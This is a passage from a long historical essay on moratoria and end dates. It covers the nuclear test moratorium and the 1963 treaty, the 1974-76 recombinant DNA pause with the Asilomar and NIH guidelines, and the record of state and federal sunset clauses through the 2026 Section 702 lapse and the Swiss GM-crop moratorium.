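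The experiments probably made the stockpile safer. Los Alamos changed one of the weapons as a result. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the high explosive in a modified weapon went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the original design would have been over a thousand times more likely to produce a significant nuclear explosion. They conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a moratorium. This safety problem was real, though a weapons laboratory has an obvious interest in the broader conclusion.

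### France as a holdout

France took no part in the Geneva talks and had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, six weeks after the American moratorium expired, and had tested three more by April 1961. These tests were awkward because France was an ally of the United States and Britain, and the Soviet Union could suspect that all three would share what France learned. The British delegate had raised the problem in 1958, asking whether a test by another country would release the parties from the proposed treaty, but received no clear answer.

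Jacobson and Stein think the fourth French test probably heightened Soviet fears, and showed that the United States and Britain could not or would not restrain France. But the French programme did not end the moratorium by itself. In June 1961, after all four tests, Khrushchev assured Kennedy in Vienna that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did.

### The Soviet resumption

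At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, in time for officials to begin drafting a reply. The first explosion came on 1 September. By the middle of the month the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range. The series was the Soviet Union's most extensive yet. On 30 October it included the largest nuclear explosion in history, which American analysts put at 58 megatons. Three days earlier, the UN General Assembly had asked the Soviet Union not to carry it out.

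Jacobson and Stein cite expert estimates that the Soviet test series took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer. The work must therefore have begun by March 1961, when Kennedy's negotiators brought new concessions to Geneva, and may have started after the failed Paris summit of May 1960. The Australian prime minister Menzies (1961) concluded in *Nuclear Test* that Soviet participation in the talks had been a sham for some time. The CIA believed that work at the test sites had gone on for many months as a contingency, and that Soviet leaders decided only in late July to resume testing, once the military case for it had grown and the crisis over West Berlin made a show of strength attractive.

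Kennedy had chosen not to make similar preparations because he believed that the United States could not keep a major effort secret and that the world would treat it as a decision to test. Much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had also dispersed within a year of the halt, and TIME's *The Atom* describes frustrated weapons scientists drifting into other fields.

| Resumption | Date | Days after the Soviet announcement |
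|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test | 1 September 1961 | 2 |
| First American test, underground and small | 15 September 1961 | 16 |
| First British test, underground | 1 March 1962 | 183 |
| First American atmospheric test | 25 April 1962 | 238 |

The last two figures reflect reluctance to test as well as a lack of preparation. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that the British government was very unwilling to resume, and that neither its military nor its scientists lobbied hard for tests. Kennedy did not announce preparations for atmospheric tests until 2 November. The United States needed almost six months from that date, close to the minimum estimated for the Soviet series.

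The Soviet head start was not decisive. The White House (1961) insisted that the existing American stockpile was wholly adequate, and the CIA thought it very unlikely that new designs could affect Soviet military strength within the next few months. The United States had a long time to respond because both sides already had large arsenals. A halt on a technology neither side yet had would not give the same protection.

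Secret preparation for open tests ended the moratorium, although critics of an uncontrolled moratorium had worried mostly about secret explosions. The monitoring network under discussion in Geneva would probably have missed this preparation, because seismographs do not detect work to ready a test site. One American proposal that addressed this gap came in the summer of 1961, when American officials offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine American test sites if the Soviet Union would allow the same. Soviet officials repeatedly rejected the idea as impractical.

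### Was it a breach?

The governments had made separate promises rather than a joint agreement. Whether the Soviet Union "broke" the moratorium, as historians often write, therefore depends on those promises.

| Government | Latest promise before 30 August 1961 |
|---|---|
| United States | To announce its intention before testing |
| Britain | Not to test while useful talks continued in Geneva |
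| Soviet Union | Not to test unless the Western powers resumed |
| France | None |

The American pledge not to test had expired twenty months earlier, so the United States could have announced a test on any day in 1960 or 1961 without breaking its promise. The Soviet Union was still bound by its 1959 pledge, which had no end date and which Khrushchev had renewed privately in Vienna less than three months before.

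The Soviet announcement justified resuming tests by citing the French tests and the tension over Berlin. The pledge contained no exception for international tension. The argument about the French tests is better, since France was a Western power, but the pledge referred to Western powers *resuming* their tests, and France had never stopped. The same statement offered an immediate agreement with the American and British governments and did not mention the French. If the French tests did release the Soviet Union from its pledge, Khrushchev's assurance in Vienna is hard to explain.

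The word "breach" is therefore accurate if it means that the Soviet Union broke its own political promise, but not if it suggests that a treaty or mutual obligation was violated. Menzies quoted the 1959 pledge against Moscow, but he also called the November 1958 tests a flagrant breach of faith. That was unfair, because Moscow had not yet promised anything and had openly claimed the right to continue testing. The first statement from the White House (1961) accused the Soviet government of hypocrisy and of disregarding the United Nations but did not mention a broken pledge, although Kennedy felt personally deceived.

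The Soviet Union drew less criticism for resuming tests first than Kennedy had expected. On 5 September, he ordered American underground tests to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The leaders meeting in Belgrade regretted the Soviet tests but criticised the United States almost as much. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the speed of the American decision may have been one reason.

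### The treaty of 1963

Two days before that order, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered Khrushchev an immediate ban, without inspectors, on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. The officials who drafted the offer mainly wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev turned it down. But it was the first time the West had agreed to rely on each country's own instruments to detect tests. In November the Soviet Union proposed a similar ban, along with an uninspected moratorium on underground tests. The West refused, partly because it wanted to be free to respond to the Soviet test series. Together, the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

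The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled on a narrower ban after the Cuban missile crisis. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty created no inspectorate because it did not cover the small underground tests that had deadlocked the negotiators for five years.

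The treaty's terms for ending the ban had little in common with those of 1958. Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration, so the ban continues without a yearly finding that progress has been satisfactory. A party may withdraw, with three months' notice to the others, if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Each party judges this for itself, so the condition is a weak legal barrier, though it does oblige a government to defend its decision. Withdrawal frees only the country that leaves, whereas Japan's notice in 1934 ended the Washington naval limits for everyone.

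Three months' notice is much longer than the two days given in 1961, but shorter than the time either side had needed to prepare a major atmospheric series. A country that prepared in secret could still give notice and start well ahead of the other. The United States addressed this risk through its own policy rather than the treaty. Burr and Montford note that the Joint Chiefs supported ratification only on conditions that became known as the safeguards. The government promised to run a vigorous underground test programme, keep its weapons laboratories strong enough to retain good scientists, maintain the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its monitoring of other countries. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

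The safeguards kept American weapons scientists from dispersing again, but they also tied the ban on atmospheric tests to continued testing underground. The treaty made underground tests routine, and the superpowers continued to use them to develop new weapons for decades, until the test halts that began in 1985. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere for good. France and China refused to sign, and China held its last atmospheric test in 1980.

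## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–1976

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to a vector, a small loop of DNA or a virus that can copy itself inside a cell. They put the combined molecule into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies. In July 1974 eleven biologists at American institutions asked colleagues worldwide to put off some of these experiments. No government was a party to the pause, and no inspectors checked on it. It had no end date, but seven months later an international conference agreed to replace most of it with safety rules. People compare later pauses in virology and genome editing to this one.

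### One laboratory stops first

The first halt involved a single laboratory. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student under Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and contacted Berg. Mertz gave up the plan, and Berg suspended the work that winter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz later found an easy way to make recombinant DNA molecules, made some with SV40, and sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

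Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then used Mertz's technique on DNA that did not come from viruses. In 1973 they became the first to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined them to copy frog DNA, and Berg learned of it only afterwards. Yi argues that Berg's restraint inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer the opportunity to do this work.

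Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

### What the Berg letter asked for

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which the committee published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains did not already have. Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to a vector. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene could spread well beyond the laboratory.

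The committee advised scientists not to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial vectors "lightly", because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop. All other recombinant DNA work could go on. The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential risks and had almost no data.

The committee stated the condition for lifting the pause twice, in different words. The version near the beginning required a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate containment. The version near the end required only "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions, which was much easier to meet. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference early in 1975.

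The letter gave the scientists an approximate date by which to decide and a group to make the decision, but it did not specify that the conference would end the pause. NIH (1976) later described the pause as lasting until a conference could meet.

### From a pause to containment rules

The conference took place at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and the participants voted on amendments by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead under safe conditions.

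*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched experiments to four levels of containment. At the lowest level, scientists wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and treated all waste. Riskier experiments also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Participants worked on designs for these organisms in unscheduled workshops, and the organisers thought this helped produce the near-unanimous result.

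The scientists had not evaluated the hazards much better by then. In their statement, they conceded that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria fare outside the laboratory, and less about whether foreign DNA would help the bacteria survive. They relied instead on the other half of the original condition, a way to stop the molecules from spreading, though much of that was still being designed.

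| Experiment | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria toxin genes | Defer | Defer | Prohibited for highly potent toxins |
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high containment for human pathogens | Prohibited if it could compromise a drug's use |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to a bacterial vector | Defer | Moderate containment, usually with weakened bacteria | Strict containment with weakened bacteria |
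| Joining mammal DNA to a bacterial vector | Caution | Moderate containment with weakened bacteria | Strict containment with weakened bacteria |

The rules for experiments with mammal DNA became stricter when the pause ended. In 1974 scientists could do these experiments after careful thought, but from 1975 they had to wait for weakened bacteria that did not yet exist. By January 1977, NIH had certified only a few combinations of bacterium and vector.

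### An insulin experiment under the guidelines

NIH's new advisory committee immediately adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules for federally funded research. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and were stricter. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), they graded physical containment from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility with air locks, and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K12. EK2 required that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this in animals.

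Singer describes a typical accident as one in which a worker swallows a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If one in 100 million EK2 bacteria survives, roughly one accident in 100,000 involving 1,000 bacteria would leave a survivor. A ten-litre culture with a billion bacteria per millilitre holds 10 trillion, and the same survival rate would leave 100,000 alive if all of them escaped. The guidelines capped cultures that made harmful products at about ten litres.

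Suppose a laboratory wanted to copy the rat insulin gene in *E. coli* in early 1977. The experiment was not on the prohibited list, since rats are not pathogens and insulin is not a potent toxin. Using a mixture of DNA fragments from a mammal other than a primate required P3 and EK2, meaning a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building and a certified weakened strain of *E. coli*. If the scientists first purified the gene to 99 percent and showed that no harmful genes were present, they could use either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once they had isolated bacteria carrying the insulin gene and shown that the inserted DNA was harmless, they could continue at P2 and EK1.

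The human insulin gene was much harder to work with. A mixture of primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 system existed, so the work could go ahead only in the few P4 facilities.

The guidelines had no expiry date, and NIH was to review them at least once a year. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how NIH relaxed them. In December 1978 NIH issued a looser version that also set a procedure for changes. Proposed changes had to be published 30 days before an open committee meeting, and NIH's director made the final decision. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for some work with the K12 strain, which about 80 percent of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee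 voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Berg's pause was therefore converted into new rules, which stayed in force by default. Scientists who wanted fewer restrictions had to argue for each change, and they usually succeeded as evidence of safety built up.

### Why it held without inspectors

Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violations of the voluntary pause. Nobody was searching for violations, so the lack of reports is limited evidence of compliance, but there are good reasons to believe that scientists complied. The field was small, and several of the scientists best able to do the deferred experiments had signed the letter. Boyer's laboratory was also a major source of the enzyme that most simplified the work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes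 self-regulation in this period to professional obligation and to NIH, which funded the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its support.

Publication helped the pause hold as well. An academic biologist gets little benefit from an experiment that nobody hears about, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach to the whole field. NIH later built on this by asking journals to have authors describe their containment. Scientists also had less reason to break the pause because the wait was short and most other experiments remained open. These incentives would not restrain someone who wanted a product or a weapon more than scientific credit.

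The pause also allowed commercial preparation to continue, since the Berg letter deferred only experiments. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their methods as a filing deadline approached. According to Yi, Berg knew of the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants seem not to have known about it.

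### Lapses under the guidelines

The known lapses came after NIH issued its guidelines. In January 1977 its advisory committee provisionally approved a new vector called pBR322, but scientists could not use it until NIH's director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been at UCSF for only a few months, apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. He used pBR322 to copy the rat insulin gene, and a colleague, Peter Seeburg, used it for the rat growth hormone gene.

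The laboratory learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the vector, but kept working with the bacteria for several weeks. Ullrich destroyed them in March, on the department head's advice, and repeated the experiment with another vector after NIH certified it on 18 April. The laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the breach. *Science* exposed it on 30 September, and Senate hearings followed, but neither UCSF nor NIH took further action.

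This lapse posed no real danger. NIH certified pBR322 in July, and Cook-Deegan considers it safer than the vector that replaced it. But the lapse weakens the case for using publication as a form of verification. Yi reports a suspicion that the published experiment did not happen as described, because the scientists completed it only three weeks after NIH certified the vector they named. If authors misreport which vector they used, readers cannot easily tell. Attitudes had also changed since 1974. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who wrote that among young scientists racing to copy the gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

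A second case, at Harvard, turned out to be only missing paperwork, but NIH held up Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cook-Deegan considers this the only deliberate violation, and says it broke the rules on human subjects more seriously than the DNA guidelines. Cline resigned as a department head and lost several grants.

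### Firms outside the rules

At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grantees, but private companies remained free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced several bills to close this gap, one of which would have halted all the research pending a risk assessment. None reached a floor vote in either house in 1977 or 1978, and a 1980 bill that would only have required companies to report their work also failed. Johnson found that most companies had chosen to follow the guidelines.

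Stanford proposed requiring companies that licensed its patent to follow the guidelines. Yi is sceptical, and the university's own licensing manager had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists.

The rules still influenced what companies did. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make medicines with recombinant bacteria. Human insulin was an obvious target, but copying the natural gene meant working in a P4 facility. Genentech instead hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines covered unknown fragments of natural DNA, which a synthetic gene does not contain, so the method avoided the restriction. Genentech produced insulin in bacteria in 1978, ahead of its academic rivals. The naval powers had also found a way around a restriction when they built cruisers in place of battleships, but Genentech's workaround removed the hazard that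 the rule addressed.

### The Cambridge moratorium

Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause that summer. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and the city council held two crowded hearings. On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Work at lower containment levels continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

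The council also created a citizens' review board. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) shows that the city manager considered appointing supporters and opponents of the research to the board but rejected the idea. The members included a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

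The council unanimously extended the three-month moratorium for another three months, partly because it wanted to see NIH's environmental impact statement first. Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* reports that university scientists had already agreed to the delay. In December the board recommended that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with additional safeguards. The council put the board's recommendations into an ordinance on 7 February 1977, after seven months of delay, by the count in The Economist's *One city's concern*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous, with support even from Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban.

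The fixed term worked in Cambridge because the council had given a board a job to do before the term ended. When the board needed more time, the scientists had little reason to object because they knew what they were waiting for. The council's power over the laboratories also helped, since Harvard and MIT could hardly move to avoid a few months' delay.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

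Critics of Asilomar object that scientists who wanted to do the experiments decided whether they were safe. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on NIH's own advisory committee, raised the concern in 1976 and suggested that NIH consult civic groups. Critics also complain that the organisers kept the agenda too narrow. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two topics, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but they did not. Yi says the agenda also left out commercial interests.

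The charge of self-interest is the weaker of the two. The scientists imposed rules on themselves that proved stricter than necessary and slowed them down while they were competing fiercely. NIH also added 14 members to its committee in December 1978, six of whom were not biologists. The Cambridge board, whose members had no stake in the research, reached much the same conclusion as the Asilomar conference. This is good evidence that self-interest did not determine the result, although the board relied on experts for its information and, according to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour had the more polished argument.

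The complaint about the agenda is harder to answer, but the best defence is that a narrow question made it possible to end the pause. Biologists could test whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but they could not settle by experiment who ought to control genetic engineering. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, wanted a much wider moratorium to last until certain conditions were met, including that the country had democratic procedures for such decisions. Its members would probably have disagreed for years about whether those conditions had been met.

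But the organisers offered no other forum for the questions they left out, and the industry went ahead without one. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for chemists to start building Genentech's insulin gene. A month later, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences meeting held up a sign that read "public debate before private profit".

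## Whether sunset clauses in legislation actually expire, 1976 to the present

The Cambridge council extended its halt once and then replaced it with an ordinance, but one city is weak evidence about the effect of end dates, and American state legislatures provide far more cases. A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Since 1976, the states have attached such dates to well over a thousand public bodies. Few of these clauses concern a technology, but a moratorium with a fixed end also lapses unless renewed, so they give some idea of how often measures with an end date actually expire.

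An ordinary statute stays in force until legislators repeal it, but one with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless its supporters pass a new bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review* (1976) created the first systematic sunset scheme. Under Colorado's process, a state department studies each regulatory agency before its end date and recommends whether to continue it. If the legislature passes no bill, the agency gets a year to wind up its affairs.

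Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, promoted the idea nationally. In 1976 its founding chairman, John Gardner, told a US Senate subcommittee that agencies should end automatically every six or eight years unless legislators recreated them, and that a thorough study should precede each decision. Texas adopted a sunset law in 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2023), the state's legislators acted partly because the public saw agencies as wasteful and intrusive, and also wanted to limit the growth of government. Many people expected agencies to disappear and budgets to shrink, but Common Cause maintained that the threat of termination was mainly a way to make legislators examine old programmes, which they tend to neglect because they get more credit for new laws.

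### How many agencies ended

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports a survey, conducted for Common Cause, of all 35 states that then had sunset laws. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies in about five years. They ended almost one in five, modified one in three, and recreated just under half with little or no change.

Later counts are lower when Ohio is excluded. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 recent reviews of boards and laws from 11 states, of which 104 ended in elimination. More than half of the 505 reviews came from Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives official totals for Texas through the 2025 legislative session.

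| Sample | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost one in five | Just under 20% |
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas, 1977–2025, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| Texas, including mergers and transfers | 603 | 96 | 16% |

These rates are per review, and agencies face repeated reviews, every twelve years in Texas. If each Texas review carried the same 7 percent risk of outright abolition, an agency would have about a 25 percent chance (1 − 0.93⁴) of being abolished over four reviews. The true figure is probably lower, because the weakest agencies tend to be abolished first.

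Terminations under state sunset laws appear to have slowed after 1982. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* cites a national total of 271 by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. The states ended about 270 bodies in the first six years and only about 54 in the next seven, although some states had abandoned the sunset process by then.

Many of the bodies that ended were doing very little. Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was functioning. In other cases another body took over the work. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and set up a committee under the nursing board to regulate them. In 2025 Texas legislators ended the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but a separate bill gave the lottery to the state licensing department. Daniels also reports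 that Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law while creating 104 new ones.

### States that gave it up

North Carolina repealed automatic termination in 1981, and eleven more of the 36 states that adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them by 1990. In a 2001 survey described in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), 32 of the 45 responding states had adopted a sunset process, and half of those had since dropped it. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in.

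The number of states that have dropped their sunset laws depends on what counts as dropping them. Baugus and Bose list only five states as having formally repealed their laws by 2010, but they put others in separate categories for inactive or irregular programmes. Daniels lists Delaware, Illinois and Nevada among the states that dropped theirs, but Baugus and Bose's later study lists them as having regular reviews. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* reports that in 1992 one state kept the sunset name but stopped its agencies from expiring automatically every six years. Its legislature must now pass a bill to end one.

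The burden of the reviews best explains why some states quit. In the Common Cause survey, a typical review took 500 staff hours, and half of the states complained that the process was too time-consuming. Alabama's lower house voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977. Daniels cites research finding that the states that quit, apart from Illinois, had weak legislatures, often with part-time members and few professional staff. Such legislatures were also the most likely to adopt sunset laws, because they needed help supervising the executive. Better-equipped states could learn from their own mistakes. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes Colorado's first five years as trial and error that eventually became cost-effective.

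### Savings and growth

Texas credits sunset review with $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. That is a good return, but the total averages less than $30 million a year, a very small part of the state's budget. Given amounts this small, it is unsurprising that Jonathan Waller found in his 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose discuss, no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

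Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much larger claim in a 2025 study, which Quandt summarises in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Using about 60 years of state data, they associate adopting sunset laws with a 27 percent rise in real GDP per person within ten years. The gains taper off after about five years, some groups of states show small or negative effects, and the average gain shrinks when the researchers exclude states that are poorly matched for comparison.

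The 27 percent figure is hard to believe as an effect of sunset laws, which mostly ended minor boards. Timing may explain some of it. Alaska, Texas and Oklahoma all adopted sunset laws in 1977, shortly before oil prices soared, and it would be hard to find states with similar economies but no sunset laws. The tapering is more plausible because it fits the early burst of terminations.

End dates may work differently for individual rules than for agencies. The Maine Wire (2022), which campaigns for less regulation, quotes a 2016 study of all fifty states that called sunset provisions "the single most important policy" for reducing regulation. Many rules could well lapse while the agencies that wrote them survive, but Quandt finds only limited evidence of economic benefits in the four states that tried this.

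### End dates in federal law

Members of Congress introduced over 70 bills in 1975 and 1976 to create some kind of federal sunset process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Congress has never adopted a general process and instead puts end dates on particular laws.

The 1994 assault weapons ban, the best-known federal sunset to run out, was also a halt on a technology. For ten years it stopped manufacturers from making certain semi-automatic firearms, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilian sale. Owners could keep the ones they had. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, and the ban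 lapsed on 13 September 2004. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have had to get a repeal through a Senate that had just voted to keep it.

The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 widened the government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other let investigators demand a wide range of business records. Congress renewed these several times, along with a 2004 power to watch suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. All three lapsed in March 2020. The House and the Senate each passed a different renewal bill, but they stopped trying to reconcile the two after President Donald Trump threatened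 a veto. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 had end dates because of Senate budget rules. A special procedure allows a simple majority to pass a tax bill, but only if the bill does not add to deficits beyond the budget period, usually ten years. The sponsors therefore set most of the cuts to expire at the end of 2010. Congress extended them for two years and then, in January 2013, made them permanent for all but the highest earners. President Barack Obama had wanted to end the cuts for high incomes, and the scheduled expiration helped him because everyone's taxes would have risen without a new bill.

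Congress repeated the pattern with the individual tax cuts of 2017, which were due to expire at the end of 2025. That July, it made most of them permanent and added new temporary deductions, including one for tips, that run through 2028. However, the increases in health insurance tax credits that Congress passed in 2021 did expire on 31 December 2025, despite a 43-day government shutdown over the issue. A bill to extend them won 51 votes in the Senate but needed 60 to proceed.

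### The lapse of Section 702

The latest large federal sunset applies to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and critics want them to obtain a warrant before searching the data for Americans. Congress passed the law in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years.

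In April 2026 the Trump administration wanted to extend FISA surveillance powers for another eighteen months without changes, but members of both parties objected. Congress passed a ten-day extension, as CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension. The Senate was unwilling to take up that bill before the deadline, so a day after the House vote both chambers agreed to a six-week extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

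The law expired on 12 June, for the first time since its enactment. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributes the failure to Trump's appointment of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to a senior intelligence post. Democrats who might have voted for the programme did not trust Pulte to run it, so the lapse did not reflect a judgement of the programme itself. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

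Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continued after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals issued under the law remain in force until they expire, and that companies must still comply. A court had approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until that approval expires on 17 March 2027.

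Both sides have since tried to choose which Congress will decide on renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before their party takes control of both chambers in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. According to *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026), a coalition of 27 groups opposes this because it expects a better chance of winning a warrant requirement in the next Congress.

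### Gene-modified crops in Switzerland

In November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing gene-modified crops commercially. The moratorium also covers gene-modified farm animals, but it permits research, including field trials, and does not ban imports of gene-modified food.

The government had meanwhile commissioned a national research programme on the risks and benefits of the crops. In 2010 parliament extended the moratorium by three years so that the researchers could finish. In 2012 they reported finding no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification, but said the crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit. A few months later parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2017. It has since extended it three more times, most recently to the end of 2030, when the moratorium, originally set for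 five years, will have lasted 25.

The reasons for waiting changed. After the research was finished, Swiss legislators wanted rules for growing modified and conventional crops near each other, and later they wanted to settle how the law should treat genome editing, which can alter a plant without adding foreign DNA. The Swiss law did not require parliament to end the halt if the research found no specific harm. The biologists of 1974 had also been vague about the condition for lifting their pause, but they had called a conference to decide on it.

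Many Swiss voters and farmers opposed the crops for reasons that a safety study could not address, such as the value of selling Swiss food as free of genetic modification, so parliament could extend the halt without ignoring the evidence. If the crops offered farmers little, extending the halt also did little harm. The case shows that a scientific finding can be weak grounds for lifting a halt when safety was only part of the reason for it.

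### The internet tax moratorium

In October 1998, the United States began a three-year moratorium on new state and local internet access taxes. Like the WTO moratorium, it applied to taxes rather than a technology. States that already taxed internet access could continue. The law also barred taxes that discriminated against online commerce, and it set up a commission to recommend a lasting policy before the moratorium ended. The commission reported in 2000 but was too divided to reach the two-thirds majority required for formal recommendations.

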